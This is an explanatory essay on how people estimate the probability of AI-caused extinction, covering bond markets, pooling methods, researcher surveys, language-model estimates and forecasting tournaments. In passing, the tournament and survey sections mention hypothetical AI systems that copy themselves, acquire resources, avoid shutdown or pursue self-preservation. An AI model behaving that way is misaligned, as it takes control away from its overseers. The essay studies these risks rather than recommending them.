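Interest rates are hard to use as a measure of P(doom) because expectations of doom and of explosive growth both raise them, so a rise would not show which one investors expected. The effect of expected doom would also be hard to detect. Hubinger's minimum estimate of 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, so if every investor agreed with him, the rate in the example would rise only from 3% to about 4%. Changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily hide a rise of that size.

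Investors may not behave as the formula assumes, either. Someone who thinks doom is likely may still save in case it doesn't come, and people often save more when they feel less certain about their future income. Rates also depend on who gets rich. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) describes a model in which households compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives, which could push rates up. But Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model by the same economist in which growth rises from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Since reasonable models disagree even about whether AI would raise or lower rates, we can't infer much from low rates about what investors expect from AI.

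Evidence from bond markets is also hard to reconcile with the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading labs released major models. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. On the simplest reading, good news about AI made investors expect slower growth, or made them less worried about extinction (or less hopeful of limitless abundance). The news could instead have moved money to wealthy people who save more, or made government debt look safer.

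Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary bonds with inflation-linked bonds that pay out on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should move their prices by the same proportion. The ratio between the two prices did change at long maturities, so in their model beliefs about extinction can't be the whole explanation. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields instead rose by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across open and closed releases together, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero. Investors may well be reacting to AI, but nobody has shown how to derive a P(doom) from their reactions.

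### Combining several people's estimates

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%, 5% and 50%. Their mean is 18.7% and their median is 5%. A third method, the *geometric mean of odds*, starts by turning each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives 1/99, 1/19 and 1. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives about 0.081. Turned back into a probability, 0.081/1.081, that is about 7.5%. The three methods also respond very differently when one person gives a more extreme answer:

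| Method | 1%, 5%, 50% | 1%, 5%, 90% | 0.001%, 5%, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.7% | 32.0% | 18.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.5% | 14.4% | 0.8% |

The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the three forecasters is right but has no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a listener who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If each is equally likely to be right, the listener's own probability should be 5.5%, the mean of the two. The drawback is that a single alarmed forecaster can supply most of the total. In the example with three forecasters, one person contributes 50 of the 56 percentage points.

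The median is a good choice when some answers may be careless, or when people may have misread the question, as several of Bensinger's respondents did. One extreme answer can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how strongly a well-informed minority disagrees. It would still be 5% if the most worried forecaster became certain of doom.

The geometric mean of odds is easiest to defend when people start from similar assumptions but have seen different evidence. In Bayesian reasoning, evidence multiplies the odds, so multiplying is also a natural way to combine them. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, proved that, under certain assumptions, this family of methods gives the same answer as treating each person's opinion as evidence and updating on it. Averaging probabilities can't do that except in trivial cases. The method requires forecasters to be careful with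 very small numbers. In the table, one person's move from 1% to 0.001% cuts the combined estimate by about nine-tenths, and an answer of exactly zero would make it zero.

Disputes about AI extinction are often more about basic assumptions, such as whether a superintelligence would seek power at all, than about scattered pieces of evidence. This favours the mean for someone who can't tell whose assumptions are right. The choice of averaging method can change what people do. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is above 10%, the mean of these three estimates supports taking it, while the median and the geometric mean of odds don't.

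## What do surveys of researchers and officials find?

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the one AI Impacts ran in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Its results are now a historical baseline rather than a guide to the field's current view.

### How AI Impacts asked the question

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to reach a whole population instead of relying on volunteers. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, and emailed the roughly 18,500 for whom they found working addresses. In a small trial, people offered $50 answered much more often than people offered nothing, so the team offered everyone $50. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. 2,778 people took part, a response rate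 of 15%.

Each participant got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly everyone also got a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming such machines would exist one day, participants divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

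| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

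As in 2022, respondents gave higher answers to the question about control than to the general one, although losing control is only one route to the same outcome. The means differed by about three points, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce in samples this large. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the groups answering them should have held similar beliefs. This makes the result clearer evidence of a wording effect than Bensinger's survey. The answers were probably higher because naming a route to disaster made the disaster easier to imagine.

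The broader question produced the opposite anomaly. If most of the danger comes from very powerful AI, assuming that such AI exists should raise the probability of disaster, yet the mean was only 9%. This may be because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which made them consider the good ones too, as a question about extinction alone does not.

The mean was less than two percentage points lower when the question set a deadline of 100 years than when it set none, a gap that could easily be chance. Either the respondents expected nearly all the danger to come within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

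Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would outperform people. Researchers collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much, and they treat such effects as a sign that AI researchers aren't accurate forecasters.

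Estimates of extinction risk barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the predicted date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. The mean answer to the main extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the median stayed at 5%. Anyone who thinks that having less time to prepare makes AI more dangerous should have become more worried. Most respondents probably gave a rough impression of the risk instead of working it out from their expectations about progress.

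Some people may also say 5% when they mean something much smaller. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. People who first saw example odds for rare events gave far lower figures. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the effect on them may well be smaller. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little, so closer attention doesn't seem to lead people to tiny probabilities. But people who are already worried are also more likely to think about the subject.

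### Did worried researchers answer more often?

A response rate of 15% leaves plenty of room for bias. On the main extinction question, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If researchers with such views were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share of the field would be about 31%. If they were three times as likely, it would be about 23%. So a strong bias could halve the reported share, but this would still not be a fringe opinion.

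In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues looked for such a bias by comparing 369 people who answered with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. The shortage of industry researchers probably had little effect on the median, which was 5% for both industry and academia. People based in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who took their first degree there gave a median of 10%, so a more balanced sample might have produced slightly higher answers.

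Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that junior people, who get less email, would be more likely to reply. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But 59% of those who did take part gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all participants. The share was 48% among people who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

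AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods probably gives the best defence of the 5% median. The median was also 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and these people had no strong prior interest in the topic to draw them to the survey. Of everyone who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit because they saw the word "extinction".

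These checks can only detect differences of opinion related to age, employer, region or prior interest. They still make the median a fairly credible measure of what the field would have answered in 2023. The mean is less reliable because it depends heavily on how many people with very high estimates chose to take part.

Other surveys suggest that concern was common but its level was uncertain. According to Grace and colleagues, a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two of the same conferences found a median estimate of only 2% for the chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. All of these answers imply far more concern than superforecasters showed in 2022, when their median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.38%.

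### The objection to the questions themselves

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. He wanted researchers to analyze each risk carefully, and doubted that most respondents were doing so.

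Dietterich's point about the assumption applies to the broader question with five outcomes. The three direct questions about extinction didn't ask anyone to assume that such machines would exist, and their mean answers were higher, so the assumption can't explain the alarming results. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam raised a complaint that is harder to answer. Van Erven took part in the survey and later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The median doubled when the survey specified loss of control as the mechanism.

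Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that people should know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should cover the question. Half of the participants also rated everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction in the survey. Some critics suspected that the survey was influenced by funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk high priority. AI Impacts answers that much of the money went to paying participants, which reduces bias, and that it could easily find such funding without having to please anyone.

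Grace also argues that people can't avoid guessing about the future, since any decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on how it will turn out. That is a good reason to ask researchers, but it doesn't make their 5% a measurement. She agrees that the answers are rough estimates and would like them to prompt more careful study. Even as rough estimates, they refuted the common belief at the time that nobody working on AI was worried about extinction.

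### A different question, a different picture

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that a team at University College London ran in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had recently posted AI-related papers online and analysed 4,260 responses. To avoid suggesting particular dangers to respondents, the survey included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

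The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives the full list. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and lost jobs at 7.1%. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive, and conclude that researchers tend to regard AI as a normal technology.

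The 3.4% is slightly too narrow to compare with the AI Impacts figures, which also cover permanent disempowerment. Another 4.0% of the answers concerned alignment and control, and 1.0% concerned disempowerment, although that category includes milder losses of agency. Together, the three shares come to at most 8.4%, which is still small for a danger to which the typical AI Impacts respondent gave a 5% chance.

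Someone could honestly give both answers. Suppose Nina, a researcher, puts the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% but names misinformation as her greatest worry, because she is almost certain that AI will spread convincing lies during the next election. If every researcher thought like Nina, AI Impacts would find a median of 5%, and the London team would find nobody who mentioned extinction. The open question counts the people whose greatest worry is extinction, but doesn't measure how likely everyone else thinks it is.

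Participants in the AI Impacts survey, who gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, also put more familiar harms first, much as the London respondents did. The survey asked 1,345 of them how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information worried the most people, with 86% choosing substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the problems by how many people chose extreme concern.

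The two surveys are still in some tension. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and someone who took that figure seriously would surely be tempted to call it their greatest worry. A reader commenting on the essay *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that such a number doesn't reflect any belief most machine-learning researchers hold, because they don't normally think about the future in probabilities of this kind and give a number because a survey asks for one.

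The wording effects in the AI Impacts survey give that view some support, since a firmly held estimate shouldn't double when the question includes a cause. But people also neglect remote risks they believe are real, such as flooding in a home they haven't insured. The low number of spontaneous mentions is therefore decent evidence that most researchers weren't thinking about extinction in 2024, but weak evidence that they considered it very unlikely.

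The London survey has the larger sample but is probably less protected against bias. The London team paid no participants and analysed responses from about 4% of the people it invited. AI Impacts, which is a rival and so not neutral, adds that the team doesn't appear to have reported checking how respondents differed from non-respondents. The team also drew on a wider population, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. We would learn more from asking the same people both questions, in random order, than from arguing further about which sample is better.

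### What goes with low concern?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. He asked how far they agreed with statements about AI and how well they knew certain concepts, rather than asking for probabilities. One concept was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another was *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

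The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first tended to see AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Respondents in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those in the first cluster also knew less about safety research. Of the respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name.

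Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments rather than rejecting them. His data are consistent with this but don't strongly support it. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know these terms from their work and worry far more than the others, so they may account for much of the correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety, which could produce the same correlation.

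Field also ran an experiment that could have distinguished between these explanations. He gave each participant one of four short texts at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, a clear statement of them would probably have had more effect. However, people can't learn a field from a short text, and only 87 people got past this stage of the survey.

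The two clusters also make the experts sound more divided than they were. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, and someone who holds both might well give a P(doom) of 2% or 5%.

### When the sample chooses itself

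Selection has a much stronger effect when people come to an event because the subject interests them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a version of AI Impacts' main question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among the AI researchers, and the median was between 40% and 60%.

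The audience's interest in the subject probably explains much of the gap, but the surveys also differed in other ways. The Harvard question included the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis, which may have led people to ignore futures in which somebody stops AI development. People chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers answered. The 50.5% is very weak evidence of what students or the public in general think.

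A sample like this can still help measure a change of opinion. If the same people answer before and after an event, their unusual starting point affects both answers, and the difference shows how much their opinions changed. The result applies only to people like them, though, and it can mislead if those who disliked the event leave before the second survey. People may also give the answer the speakers seem to want, or return to their old view within a week. A stronger design would be to choose attendees at random, then survey both those who attended and those who didn't a month later.

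Invitations can shape a sample just as strongly. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on AI safety gave a median P(doom) of 25% and a mean of 34%, and the guest list was disputed. In a group this small, inviting 20 more people who each answered 1% would have lowered the mean from 34% to about 26%. The survey is a reasonable record of what those 59 people believed, but AI safety has no agreed list of members from which to draw a fair sample.

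### Do researchers want to slow down?

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Their answers were split almost evenly. About 35% chose slower progress, including only 5% who chose much slower progress, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% chose the current speed.

A survey reported in November 2026 found that more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result measures a different preference from the 2023 one, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress, while frontier development means only the most capable systems. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical AI and a halt to the race for superintelligence could have answered "faster" in 2023 and "slower" in 2026 without changing their mind. Opinion may well have shifted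 too, after three years of rapid progress.

Respondents to the 2023 question also had to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the fear of falling behind less careful rivals, which is the main reason companies give for continuing. Someone might support a slowdown on those terms but oppose one that bound only their own country. Even a large majority in favour of slowing down would not imply a high P(pause), because researchers can want a pause without expecting governments to agree on one. Surveys can also measure how much danger people would tolerate, as one on national security did, which differs from how much danger they expect.

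### Putting the question to language models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' main question. Kauk ran each model five times on November 6, asking for a probability, a range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

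The narrow range is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be. Developers train the models on much of the same text, which probably includes the AI Impacts results and many news stories about them, so the models' agreement may mostly reflect that text. In the study, 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities. Developers also shape how their models answer sensitive questions. As Kauk points out, the models' answers may therefore suggest an agreement about AI risk that doesn't exist among people.

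The typical estimate rose with the model's price, from 7.0% for models that cost $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) to 13.2% for models that cost $16. Price is a rough guide to capability, so the rise could reflect better judgment of the risk, but it could also occur because expensive models recall published estimates better or were trained differently. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, which is some evidence against the idea that growing capability drives the estimate up.

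Longer reasoning made little difference to the best guess, though it raised the upper end of the range by a few points. This is at least as consistent with recalling an estimate as with calculating one, since a model that calculated the risk step by step might reach a different answer with more steps. Loss of control over AI was the chosen cause in 88% of the answers. However, the prompt offered only four causes, and the question was about extinction or disempowerment, so this doesn't contradict the London researchers' greater worry about malicious use.

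The study does show that people who ask a chatbot for its P(doom) are likely to get a figure near 10%, with little sign of how much human experts disagree. It also provides a baseline for later models. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates follow measured capabilities, and whether they persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If a model trained without those estimates still produced 10%, it would be much harder to dismiss the figure as a repetition of what people have published.

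## What do forecasting tournaments and expert panels find?

Survey respondents may spend only a few minutes thinking about the chance of human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, including AI experts and superforecasters, to think about it for months, and offered them money to change each other's minds. At the end, the AI experts still considered extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

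### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of its results. The experts' fields included AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, explains how it came about in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had noticed many people citing Toby Ord's estimates, which were one philosopher's opinion. They could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all the main risks together.

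The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered them $2,000 to $10,000, depending on their engagement and accuracy.

Participants first forecast alone, then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set aside bonuses for accuracy on short-range questions and used reciprocal scoring for long-range ones.

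They counted an event as an AI catastrophe if AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if AI reduced the population below 5,000. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives the final medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
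| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction by AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups' estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 differed by about ten percentage points, and their estimates for extinction differed by less than three. But the ratio between the estimates was larger for extinction (about eight to one) than for catastrophe (about six to one). Karger thinks the right comparison depends on how someone will use the forecast. A person who multiplies the chance of extinction by the harm it would do will get a result about eight times as large with the experts' figure as with the superforecasters'. A person who only wants the chance of catastrophe to stay below 5% would be alarmed by the experts' 12% but not by the superforecasters' 2%.

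The experts and the superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, probably because there is a long record of asteroid strikes to work from. But the nuclear experts put the chance of extinction by nuclear war at roughly 0.5%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%. So the AI experts weren't the only specialists who feared their own subject more than outsiders did. Specialists may know something that outsiders don't, or people who fear a danger may be more likely to spend their careers on it.

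The experts were also what Karger calls a convenience sample, made up of people willing to join a project lasting several months. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes the tournament report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may have raised the experts' estimates, but it's unlikely to explain all of their concern. AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group of researchers the same year and found a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The superforecasters who took part may also have been more worried than superforecasters in general, since three others told Karger that they wouldn't join because they didn't think the risks were real.

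### What the two groups disagreed about

The superforecasters weren't especially sceptical about AI's abilities. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of capabilities. The superforecasters typically expected one in 2060, and the experts in 2046. The groups differed much more about how such systems would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

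Many of the sceptical arguments were about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. The sceptics also expected people to defend themselves, and to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger would be obvious. Worried participants replied that people would hand over control because AI would run those systems so much more efficiently. They also pointed out that an attack might need to succeed only once, and that an AI system able to improve itself might find methods nobody has thought of. These disagreements were hard to settle with the facts available in 2022.

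After the tournament, the organisers asked some of the participants to assume that AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, which suggests that the dispute was not mainly about when such AI would arrive. Extending the deadline to 2200 brought the groups closer, with the superforecasters at 3% and the experts at 7%. These follow-up questions defined extinction less carefully, and only about 23 experts answered them, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

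A separate group of several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI by 2100, between the figures for the two groups in the tournament. The organisers then showed them the known odds of some rare events, and their median fell to one in 30 million. Grace and colleagues cited this effect as a reason to doubt small percentages. In a later test, the organisers removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have wanted to say "very unlikely" without having a particular probability in mind. When Karger gave the interview, nobody had run these tests on superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute expected the examples to affect them less, partly because most of the experts had already thought about the subject.

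The two groups agreed much more about priorities than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. The one exception came in the survey after the tournament. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, the superforecasters gave more to nuclear war than to AI. They seem to have thought nuclear war was the larger danger but AI was more neglected.

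### Why the arguments changed so little

In their private forecasts at the start, the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.5%, and the AI experts put it at 6%. By the end, the superforecasters had lowered their forecast to 0.38% and the experts had lowered theirs to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start.

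Even that modest change may not have come from persuasion. Karger suggests that news during those months could have reassured the experts, as more people began to work on AI safety. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that dropouts affected the final figures much, but says they are a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their estimates.

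Participants partly blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning by the time they came. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another said they had never seen a written comment thread change anyone's mind about something so complicated, and wished the teams could have talked on calls. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing". In some exchanges, an expert cited Ord's estimates, a superforecaster asked why anyone should trust one philosopher, and the discussion made no further progress.

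Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased forecaster who expected the danger to arrive in 30 years would forecast in the same way. The second is better evidence, but it shows only that worried people misjudged others' opinions, and they could still be right about AI.

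Short-range results give little basis for trusting one group over another. The most and least worried participants made similar short-range forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

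In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller follow-up that covered only AI. This *adversarial collaboration*, a joint project between people who disagree, brought together 11 participants who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts who had given low estimates in the tournament. The worried participants were recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Recruiting them this way addressed a complaint that the tournament's experts hadn't made the best case for concern.

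The 22 participants worked together online for about eight weeks, reading background material, writing forecasts, questioning outside experts and arguing on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 30. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.1%, and the worried group's was 25%. Neither group changed its long-term estimates, according to the study's abstract on Philip Eyrikson Tetlock's Wharton School faculty page.

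Karger and his colleagues had four possible explanations for such a stubborn disagreement:

- The two sides hadn't properly engaged with each other's arguments.
- They expected different things to happen in the next few years.
- They had different expectations about the longer run.
- They disagreed about how the world works in general, with AI as just one example.

He rejects the first because most participants could follow the other side's reasoning by the end. That is partly a judgment call, and the worried group put in far fewer hours. But 30 hours is still much more than survey respondents spend, and he saw no sign that another thousand hours would have produced agreement.

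To test the second explanation, the participants forecast dozens of events that might happen by 2030 and estimated how each would change their view of the risk. Even the best of these questions would close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap on average. The event that mattered most to the worried group was an independent body, such as the testing organisation METR, concluding that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This would also have raised the sceptics' estimate, from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only a 1% chance, so they expected the answer to change their estimate very little.

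This result is limited because the participants considered one event at a time, and several surprises together might change their forecasts much more. Like the conditional trees, it also relies on people's guesses about how they would change their minds.

Karger found more support for the long-run explanation. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the worried group at 40%. Besides extinction, these outcomes included cases in which AI caused the population to fall by at least half and human wellbeing to fall sharply.

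Both sides therefore expected extremely capable AI this century and saw a substantial chance that AI would eventually go terribly wrong, but they disagreed about how soon. At a constant yearly rate, a risk that reaches 30% after 1,000 years would reach about 2.7% by 2100, whereas the sceptics' estimate for 2100 was 0.1%. Some of this difference arises because the 1,000-year question covered more outcomes, but the sceptics evidently expected a long and fairly safe period after AI overtook people at most work. They would have to explain what keeps people safe during that period and why it later stops working, while the worried group would have to explain why the danger comes so soon after the capability.

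The participants also argued from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before predicting a sudden break. The worried group started from the arrival of humans, which led fairly quickly to the extinction of several other species. There may have been a similar difference in the larger tournament, where people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have been gloomy by temperament, believed that societies respond badly to any new danger, or thought that AI itself would make pandemics and wars more likely.

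The results help identify what the two sides disagree about, and they suggest that more debate about next year's models won't settle the disagreement. They can't show how common either view is, because the twenty-two participants were chosen for their opposing views.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents the institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys a larger group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

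In the ninth round, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the institute asked about catastrophes under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. If progress is slow, AI will be a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI will match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. As in the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

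| Progress up to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as roughly a fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the rapid figure is more than 12 times the slow one. The experts still expected most of the danger to come after 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI equals the best humans by 2030, yet half of the 10% risk falls after 2050.

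Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected that a *warning shot*, meaning a smaller disaster or near-disaster, would first alarm people into adopting protective rules. The panel gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

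The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause was 15% if progress is rapid. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main non-AI risks were also substantial. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a risk from AI. If a government uses AI to help plan a war it would have fought anyway, one expert may blame the deaths on AI and another on the war.

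Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Respondents most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave it an even chance of happening by 2035. If that assumes the event happens by 2050, the experts' estimates imply about a 31% chance by 2035 (half of 62%).

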